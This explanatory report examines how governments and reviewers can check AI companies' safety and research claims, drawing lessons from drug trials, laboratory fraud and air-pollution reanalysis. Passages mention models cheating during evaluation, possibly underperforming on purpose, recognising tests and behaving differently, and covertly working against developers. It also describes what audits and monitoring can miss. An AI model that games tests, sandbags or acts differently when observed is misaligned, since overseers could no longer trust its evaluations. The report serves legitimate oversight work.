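# How public bodies can examine AI companies' research findings without relying on the companies' own reports

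## What do AI companies know that outsiders cannot see, and why is their own account not enough?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also do most of the research on them. Firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train large general-purpose models, test them for dangerous abilities, use them in their own work and keep the logs of how customers use them. Governments need the results of this research to decide what to permit, restrict and prepare for, but most of what they receive comes in a form the company has chosen.

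A company's own account of its findings is a self-report, in which the company chooses what to measure, what to publish and how to word it. The alternative is for an outside reviewer, a person or organisation that the company neither owns nor governs, to examine its systems, data or claims. The reviewer's narrowest task is verification, which means checking whether a specific claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "audit" for a broader outside examination that uses non-public information to verify a company's claims and judge its systems and practices against a standard. Few rules specify when a company must submit to outside review. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs an institute that campaigns for audits, said in an interview for Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that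 the companies "kind of write their own rules".

### Four kinds of finding

Some findings concern models that nobody outside the company has used. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it does not plan to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Staff use both models "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also reported a "noticeable improvement" from Model 2 on many internal tasks, which outsiders cannot check without access to the model.

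Companies also hold records of training and of internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before any public release. Anthropic disclosed an example from such records in August. The company runs filters that block attempts to get help building a biological weapon, but from May 2025 until April 2026 those filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Testing the public product would not have revealed this. Two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that companies have many times left safeguards off the models they run internally, though only the companies know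 how many times.

Companies also hold data on users and economic effects. OpenAI has published an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. A labour ministry would want to know whether that is right, and for which workers, but it lacks the records behind the figure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and found that usage data and economic impact were among the most opaque topics, along with training data and computing power.

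Scientific results such as mathematical proofs are an exception, because a published proof contains the evidence needed to check it. Wan and colleagues mention AI models' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is modest by the standards of late 2026. Any competent mathematician can read a published solution to an Olympiad problem and decide whether it is correct. But the solution does not show how many attempts failed, how much computing the company used or how much a person helped, and a public body needs those facts to infer from the proof what the model can do.

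### How the findings reach public bodies

Regulators need this material to enforce rules and to judge whether a particular model requires intervention. Legislators need it earlier, when they are deciding whether to have rules. Convenors, the third group, gather evidence and people for a public decision. They include legislative committees, academies, expert panels and summit secretariats, and they have the difficult job of presenting findings to people who may distrust both the company and each other.

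The document outsiders see most often is the system card, which a company publishes with a model to describe its test results and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the dangers a company's models pose, often with a private version and a redacted public one. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, and SiliconANGLE put the August 2026 edition at 186 pages. Companies disclose much of the rest in blog posts and research papers. Executives also testify before legislatures, but how useful their answers are depends on whether members know what to ask. Some jurisdictions, including California, now require some of this disclosure by law, but the companies still write it themselves.

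Anthropic says it removes passages from the public versions of its risk reports if they could help someone misuse a model, or if they would expose commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The company's technical staff and some external reviewers can read the full version, and Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. Both grounds are reasonable, but they leave the company to judge what benefits the public. The reports also go out of date quickly. The August edition covered events up to 15 July, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

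By one measure, AI companies are disclosing less than they did. The average score in Wan and colleagues' index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes to the index, which in 2025 used revised indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But some of it comes from companies no longer publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

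### Four faults of self-report

A company can publish every result it has and still mislead if it never ran the test that would have produced a damaging one. Evidence sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, show how much the choice of tests varies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both tested their flagship models for the ability to manipulate people, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes no such test. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model, meaning a controlled experiment that compares how far people get towards causing harm with and without the model. The reasons may be innocent, since such trials are slow and Anthropic had run them on an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Brundage and colleagues point to a less innocent reason, internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their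 work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead.

A company can also mislead readers without lying, by publishing only some of its results. Suppose its researchers run 20 independent tests for effects that do not exist, and each test has a 5% chance of showing an effect anyway. The chance that none of them shows an effect is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false finding is about 64%. If the company publishes one such finding and withholds the other results, readers see what looks like an ordinary result with a 5% error rate.

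The standard repair is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.25% per test, the chance of a false finding somewhere among the 20 drops back to just under 5%. But the repair needs the number 20, and only the company has it. (Tests that draw on the same users or the same data are not independent, so the 64% is a guide to the size of the problem and no more.)

In safety testing, the convenient result for a company is usually to find nothing, and selective reporting can produce that result. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 80% of the time when it is present, and a company runs the test once on each of five dangerous versions of a model. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one clean result is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, and a careless or cynical company could publish only that result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI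 tests, includes a question about whether the developer ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it. It also has an entry for "file-drawer" risk, the risk that researchers obtained results they never reported.

Favourable wording is harder to identify. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions where a great deal depends on it) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The change was hardly flattering, but a legislator can learn only its direction from those words, not its size, and cannot compare "low" with the risk that an aviation regulator would tolerate. A related complaint is safetywashing, which *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes as creating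 an appearance of safety through disclosures or formal metrics that do little for actual safety. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers made the same charge about companies that market a product as safer than its rivals when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

The last problem is that outsiders often cannot repeat a doubtful experiment, as another group could in most sciences, because the materials are private. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 fell below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement partly by testing the model on 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments and 20 problems that had each held up its staff for at least a day. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research partly from a company officer's qualitative judgement, which was based on day-to-day use of the model inside the firm. Both methods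 are sensible, and a model is less likely to have seen the answers to private problems, but no outsider can rerun either method. Published tests are often not much easier to check. Wan and colleagues found that companies frequently give too little detail for anyone to reproduce their evaluations, and that none adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the test questions.

Better public documents would help with some of this, but outsiders still could not tell whether a company had softened or withheld a negative finding. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely contains enough detail for that.

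### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

A dispute over what OpenAI chose to publish became public in December 2025, when Wired reported on departures from the company's economic research team. According to eWeek's summary of the report, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham left in September. His farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing rigorous research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Wired's sources said that at least one other member of the team had also left. Some people, speaking anonymously, suggested that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses and preferred positive results, including the figure of 40 to 60 minutes saved a day.

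OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, the year before, and that the team's rigorous analysis covered where benefits were emerging and where disruption might arise. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company putting AI into the world, and not only a research institution, it had to "take agency for the outcomes".

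The evidence on either side is thin. Much of the allegation rests on anonymous sources and on a message the public has not seen in full. Cunningham is a serious witness, since he co-authored OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, and he now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to METR's staff page *Tom Cunningham*. Brundage said on leaving OpenAI in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics he thought important, and he has since built his career on arguing for outside checks. On the other side, Friedlander's reply is mostly about how much the team publishes, but a team can publish more papers every year and still shelve the unwelcome ones. A list of the projects the team started, showing which ones it dropped and why, would settle the matter, and if anyone has that list, OpenAI does.

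### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that the Institute sent to each company. No company did better than a C+ overall. (The Institute prints both C and C+ for OpenAI's score of 2.28.)

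| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
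| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

The evidence sheets are more useful than the grades. One indicator covers whether the company commissions independent experts to verify its internal tests for dangerous capabilities and to assess how it interpreted them. The entry is "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies' flagship models. Four of the nine companies had outside organisations run separate tests before release, but those tests do not check the companies' own results. METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's company-wide risk reports.

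Outside testers do not control what the public hears about their findings. The Future of Life Institute recorded that OpenAI publishes excerpts from testers' reports in wording both sides agree on, but OpenAI has the final say over what goes into the system card. Google DeepMind writes its own summaries of its testers' findings and also has the final say. OpenAI also said that its own staff had begun using the model widely before outside testing finished.

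The Institute cannot verify what companies claim and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so the Index is largely a careful summary of self-reports. Its evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's August disclosures. The grades also reflect some of the Institute's own views. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and a reader who rejects that call will discount the grades a little, but this is no reason to discount the blank row on independent review.

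### What self-report does well

Companies know their systems better than anyone else does. Their staff have the training history and the failed runs, and they work with unreleased models all day. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum argues on these grounds that outside assessments complement internal safety processes and do not replace them. The Forum has an obvious interest in saying so, since it is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, accept that company statements may benefit from insider access but think they lack credibility.

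Companies do publish findings that embarrass them. The public knows about the eleven months of missing bioweapon filters because Anthropic put the figures in its own risk report, which a company determined to hide the lapse would not have done. But the lapse ended in April and the public didn't learn of it until August, and disclosing one problem doesn't show that a company has disclosed them all. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the risk report but had not done so, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one next time.

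Published self-reports also let others hold a company to what it has said. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* argues that, for models whose weights anyone can download, selective disclosure is harder to sustain when the documentation has to agree with the developer's usage policy and licence terms. Every outside check also starts from the company's records. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic provided an internal review of its report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. Without such records, METR would have had much less to review.

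The practical issue is how much of that material outsiders can see and how freely they can then speak about it. Interest in this is growing. The White House says that leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that reviewers working inside a company will show it their full findings before they publish anything, so the terms on which they may publish matter. There are several named arrangements for outside review, and they differ a good deal.

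| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Black-box access | The reviewer sees only what goes into the model and what comes out |
| White-box access | The reviewer can also examine the model's internals |
| Embedded assessment | Outside reviewers work inside the company, with access to some internal systems, records and staff |
| Employee-like access | The reviewer's access is comparable to that of company staff who do similar risk work |
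| Redaction right | The company may, under the contract, remove material from the reviewer's report before publication |
| Meta-transparency | The reviewer may tell the public what access it had, what the company refused or redacted, and how that affected the conclusions |
| Attestation | The company formally states that something is so, for example that what an employee told a reviewer is correct |

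## How do other fields check findings that rest on private data?

Public decisions in other fields also depend on data that outsiders cannot see. Drug companies run trials of their own products, chemical makers pay for safety tests on theirs, and studies of air pollution use medical records that researchers have promised to keep confidential. Each field has found ways to check such findings, usually after something went wrong.

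### Medicines

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a company to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people. The application includes a protocol, or written plan, for each study. For later trials, which measure whether the drug works, the protocol must cover the number of patients, the control group, the measurements and the steps to reduce bias. The company may not give the drug to anyone until the application takes effect, which happens after 30 days unless the FDA orders a halt. The company must submit any later plan to drop a control group to the FDA before making the change. It must also report any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused within 15 days, or within 7 days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

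The company files again when it wants to sell the drug. eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* requires this second application to report every investigation of the drug that the company sponsored, including controlled trials it abandoned. The application contains data on each patient in the main trials, and the case forms for anyone who died or dropped out because of an adverse event. The FDA can also ask for enough of the drug to repeat the company's laboratory tests three times. A company would struggle to hide a failed trial at this stage, because the FDA already has the protocol.

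FDA statisticians then run their own analyses of the raw data, and their reviews give a fuller record than the medical journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the two records for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%), but in the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials looked positive (94%).

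| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journals published eleven trials as positive even though the drug had failed on the main outcome named in the protocol. Each article highlighted some other result, and nine left out the failed outcome. As a result, the drugs' average advantage over placebo looked about a third larger in the journals (0.41 standard deviations) than in the FDA's data (0.31).

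Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also probably counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared only in articles covering several trials at once. Each drug did beat placebo when the researchers pooled its trials. But the FDA had the right figures while doctors were reading the wrong ones, so a regulator's private access to data can protect its own decisions while doing little for anyone else's. For the eight older drugs, the researchers had to get the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had used freedom of information law.

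The published record has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. In the meantime, leading journals had said they would refuse unregistered trials, and Congress had required companies to register trials publicly and post basic results. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably played a major role in the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity may have had a similar effect. Enforcement has been lax. The government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected, and many journals still published trials that were registered late or not at all.

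### Tamiflu

A long dispute over the influenza drug Tamiflu gave outsiders a chance to work from the kind of evidence that regulators see. Before the 2009 pandemic, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the drug, which health agencies expected to prevent complications and keep people out of hospital. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most, and perhaps all, claims of these benefits to a single 2003 analysis of ten trials run by the manufacturer, Roche. The FDA had concluded that the same trials did not show fewer complications and had required the label to say so, but it never challenged the other US agencies that claimed more.

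Doshi and the other two were reviewing the drug for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. They had challenged the claim about complications in 2009 and now wanted the clinical study reports. Companies write these reports for regulators, and they can run to thousands of pages. Each includes the trial's protocol, its analysis plan and detailed tables of results. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports that, in a set of German drug assessments, study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items needed to judge a trial, compared with 46% for journal articles.

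Roche first offered the data under a contract that would have kept both the data and the contract's existence secret, and the reviewers refused to sign. In December 2009 Roche publicly promised full reports on the ten trials within days, but supplied only parts of them, about 3,200 pages. It gave changing reasons for withholding the rest: it cited patient confidentiality, questioned the reviewers' independence, and told them they already had everything they needed. A freedom of information request to the European Medicines Agency produced tens of thousands more pages, but even the agency lacked full reports on at least 15 trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

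The reviewers eventually obtained 107 full reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and had no significant effect on hospital admissions. For every 22 adults treated, about one extra patient vomited. The trials could not show whether the drug prevented complications such as pneumonia, because none had defined what counted as a complication. The full reports also revealed serious adverse events in trials whose published articles had reported none.

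Roche disputed the review, calling its methodology "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later Roche-funded analysis that found a benefit only in patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza, whereas the Cochrane reviewers had counted everyone who took the drug for suspected influenza. Some specialists still defend the drugs, partly because of observational evidence on hospital admissions and deaths, according to CIDRAP's *Experts say recent network meta-analysis won't change flu antiviral practices*. But all 107 reports have been public since 9 April 2014, according to Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), so people who disagree about which patients to count can now run the analysis both ways.

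### Chemicals

All of this assumes that the underlying data are real, but in the 1970s the FDA discovered that many of the animal data it received were not. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a contractor near Chicago, performed a large share of American toxicology tests for makers of drugs, pesticides and other chemicals. In 1976 FDA investigators compared its reports with its laboratory records and found that they did not match. Staff had invented results and concealed animal deaths, and some animals had decomposed too far for anyone to examine their tissues. US and Canadian regulators later reviewed the laboratory's pesticide studies and found most of them invalid. A federal jury convicted three former Industrial Bio-Test officials of fraud in 1983.

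The manufacturers chose and paid the laboratory that tested their products, though it was nominally independent of them. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat later showed that this arrangement can distort what auditors report.

The FDA responded in 1978 by issuing rules called Good Laboratory Practice. Under these rules, a laboratory writes a protocol before the study starts and makes one person, the study director, responsible for the whole study. Staff sign and date each observation as they make it, and they must leave the original entry legible if they correct it. A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work and checks the final report against the raw data. The laboratory then archives the raw data and specimens for years, so an FDA inspector can trace a number in the report back to the notebook where it was recorded.

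The FDA will not consider a study from a laboratory that refuses inspection. A company applying to sell a drug must state whether each animal or laboratory safety study followed the rules, and explain any that did not. Inspectors do not normally see the notes that a laboratory's quality assurance unit keeps on the problems it finds, though they can ask managers to certify that the internal inspections took place. This exemption gives staff less reason to avoid writing problems down.

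Good Laboratory Practice makes it much harder to fake a study, but it does little to ensure that the study was worth doing. A laboratory can follow every rule and still use too few animals to detect the harm it is looking for.

### Air pollution

In the best-known dispute over air pollution data, industry wanted to see records held by university researchers and a charity. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 adults and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other factors. A 1995 study of American Cancer Society records on about 550,000 adults found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted areas. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the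 data, but the researchers objected that they had promised participants confidentiality. Social media companies have since raised the same objection when researchers ask for their data.

Harvard and the Cancer Society turned to the Health Effects Institute, a research body that the EPA and the motor industry have jointly funded since 1980. The Institute appointed an expert panel, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to reanalyse both studies. Krewski's team had access to the individual records but had to keep them confidential. It checked samples of the computer files against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and recalculated the published results. It then tested whether the results would disappear if it changed the statistical models or added variables such as other pollutants and local social conditions.

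The team reported in 2000 that its recalculated differences in death rates were within a couple of percentage points of the originals, and that the link between fine particles and deaths held in most of the alternative analyses. But the link was stronger among people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data it weakened when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant.

Carmakers had helped to pay for the reanalysis, so opponents could not easily dismiss it as the EPA defending itself. The political fight over data continued, though. In January 2021 the EPA issued a rule giving less weight to studies whose data outsiders could not reanalyse, and a federal court threw the rule out within weeks.

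### Which of these methods would work for AI?

The checks in these cases depended mainly on five features: registration of studies before results were known, access to raw data, inspection, independent reanalysis and joint funding. These are difficult to apply to AI because products change within months, researchers have not settled how to test them, and much of the evidence concerns how a company behaves.

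Registration would reveal how many tests a company had run. An AI company would file each planned safety test with a public body, giving the exact model version, the number of attempts and the result that would count as a warning. Drug companies do not have to wait 30 days before every study, and such a wait would be unworkable for AI tests because new models arrive every few months. Once a drug company's first application is in effect, it can begin a further study as soon as it has sent the FDA the protocol and an ethics board has approved it. The rules also allow looser protocols for the earliest trials in people, and AI testers would need similar latitude because models often do things that test designers did not expect.

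Cheating a register would be easier for AI companies than for drug companies. A secret drug trial needs patients, doctors and a willingness to break the law, whereas an AI company could run a test overnight and register it in the morning, after seeing the result. Someone would therefore need to check the register against the company's computer logs, and have the right to read them. The register would also need a penalty that companies take seriously. The FDA can refuse to let a company sell its drug, but the public trial registry has had to rely on fines that nobody collects.

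The raw data from an AI test are the prompts, the model's full responses and actions, the settings and the scores. Software can record all of this automatically, so it should be easier to collect than patient records. Some of the data could help a person build a weapon, and logs of ordinary use contain private conversations. These are good reasons to restrict access, but Krewski's team showed that people can work on confidential records and publish their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. Roche's proposed contract is a useful example of terms to refuse. Reviewers would also need a preserved copy of the model that the company tested, the equivalent of a drug sample, because the version on sale may have changed by the time they arrive.

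Inspection works best for questions about conduct. An inspector comparing Anthropic's safety policy with its system records might have found the gap in the company's bioweapon filters, while reanalysing test scores would not have. Good Laboratory Practice also works fairly well when methods are unsettled, because it mostly requires a laboratory to write down what it will do, do it and keep the evidence. An AI company could meet that standard today, but it could do so with a weak test, so somebody would still have to judge the test itself.

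An inspector of animal studies can examine finished work, but an AI system may change during the inspection. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. They would use automated monitoring for the parts of a system that change fastest and periodic deep reviews for matters that change more slowly, such as governance.

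Independent reanalysis is probably too slow to inform decisions about releasing a model. The air pollution reanalysis took about three years, and an AI company can replace its best model several times in that time. Reanalysis would be more useful for questions that outlast any one product, such as whether OpenAI's estimate of the time its AI saves users is right. It is more valuable when the methods for answering such questions are unsettled, because a second team can find out whether a result depends on one debatable choice.

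Joint funding would be the hardest feature to copy. The Health Effects Institute's two funders had different interests in its findings, so neither could easily accuse it of working for the other. A body funded only by AI companies would lack that protection. Adding public money would help only if the government were willing to hear bad news about an industry it may also be trying to promote.

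## What must an outsider see to check a company's claim?

FDA investigators needed Industrial Bio-Test's laboratory records to show that its staff had invented results, because tests of the finished drugs could not have shown this. The evidence an outsider needs to check an AI company's claim also depends on the claim. A reviewer needs only the chatbot to check that it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but needs the company's logs to check that its safety filters ran on all its traffic last year.

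Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising outside reviews around safety claims that the developer states and evaluators try to verify or falsify. Apollo wrote the principles for the risk that a model might covertly work against its developer, but the method would suit most other risks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessors can confirm a company's results, test their robustness by applying an independent method to the same question, or supplement the company's work with expertise it lacks. These jobs require different access. A virologist supplying expertise may need only the model and a good set of questions, while a reviewer confirming a reported score must know exactly how the company produced it. The Forum describes practices that its members use "where appropriate", which leaves each company to judge when it needs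 an outsider.

### The argument over black-box access

In early 2024, outside reviewers of the leading commercial models could do little more than enter prompts and read the replies. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that this was too little in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). A finite set of prompts can show that a model sometimes fails, but without further assumptions it cannot show that the model never does, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all. They also distinguished access to the model from "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Even full access to a model's internal numbers does not show a reviewer how the company tested it.

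Some companies have argued for less access. According to Casper and colleagues, Google said while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box tests and treats them as the minimum for an audit. These tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and show how the system would behave in practice. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Since then, reviewers have obtained more than black-box access in a few cases, including models' written reasoning and companies' internal records.

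### What each kind of access can test

Anyone with an account can test the public product. If a company claims that its chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, an outsider can send it such requests and count the refusals. But the outsider cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter.

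If a company gives reviewers privileged access, with the filters switched off and several versions of the model to compare, they can test a claim that the model could not help a novice make a weapon even if every safeguard failed. Brundage and colleagues consider versions without guardrails necessary for estimating the worst case. But these tests measure only what reviewers get the model to do, so they cannot rule out that the model is underperforming, or that a little more training would bring out a dangerous ability.

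Reviewers can look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. When METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI before its release, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident, so part of its conclusion depended on the company's word. A model may not write down everything that affects its answer, so finding no signs of deliberate underperformance is weaker evidence than finding some.

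White-box access lets reviewers examine the calculations that produce a model's text. The model uses weights, which the company set during training, to turn each prompt into a long series of numbers called activations. A reviewer who has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer. This usually finds weaknesses faster than trial and error. The reviewer can also fine-tune the model (train it briefly on new examples) to see whether an ability that the company tried to remove comes back.

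Casper and colleagues gave the example of a claim that a model does not tailor its answers to a user's politics. With prompts alone, a reviewer can only collect examples in which it did not. White-box access also lets the reviewer train a simple program to guess from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. If the program succeeds, that is weaker evidence that the model does tailor its answers, since a model may hold the information without using it. Casper and colleagues accepted that such methods were imperfect and that nobody could yet analyse a large model thoroughly. A reviewer also cannot tell from the weights how many times the company ran a test before it published a result.

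To check a company's claim, reviewers need the records of training and testing. Complete logs would show whether a published score was the only one or the best of twenty, and the training data would show whether the model had already seen the test questions. Reviewers can sometimes reject a conclusion from the records without using the model. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, for reasons that included its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Even complete records may not show what managers did about a bad result, or what staff never wrote down.

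Some claims are about how people at a company will act, such as a promise to delay a launch if the safety team objects. To check one, an outsider needs meeting notes, release checklists and interviews with staff who remember what happened when a deadline was close. Reviewers of a launch decision would also need the test results, because interviews will not establish whether the safety team was right about the model.

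Reviewers may be unable to publish much of what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redacted evidence in general terms. Readers can therefore see what a well-informed reviewer concluded, but not much of the reasoning behind it.

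### How many clean tests support a claim?

Even with the right access, a reviewer can run only so many tests, and that number limits what anyone can conclude from them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a fraction *p* of prompts of a certain kind. If a reviewer draws *n* such prompts at random and tests each one independently, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

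If a system fails each test independently with probability *p*, a reviewer who runs *n* tests has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of seeing no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. If the true rate were higher, the reviewer would see at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. With no failures, 300 tests support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 30,000 tests support a claim that it is below 0.01%.

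Whether that is good enough depends on how many people use the product. If it receives a million prompts of this kind a day, a failure rate of 1% means 10,000 dangerous answers daily, and a rate of 0.01% still means 100. A reviewer who ran only 300 tests on a model with the lower rate would have about a 97% chance of seeing no failures.

If 300 tests produce no dangerous answers, that supports a claim that the rate of dangerous answers is "below 1%" only if the tests are independent and the grader catches every dangerous answer. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten prompts may provide little more evidence than ten independent tests, and ten clean tests support only "below 26%". If the person or program grading the answers misses half of the dangerous ones, 300 clean results support only "below 2%".

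The bound's most serious limit is that it applies only to prompts like those in the sample. An evaluator who tests only single questions in English learns little about how the model responds in Swahili or in conversations that last for hours. An attacker, however, will keep trying prompts until one works instead of drawing them at random. Searches that use a model's internals are better suited to that threat because they look for the worst case rather than estimate an average. Some models also recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

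### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues built on the argument about access by proposing a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors see | What they can detect | What they can miss |
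|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
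| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, with white-box access; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply; collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, through several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

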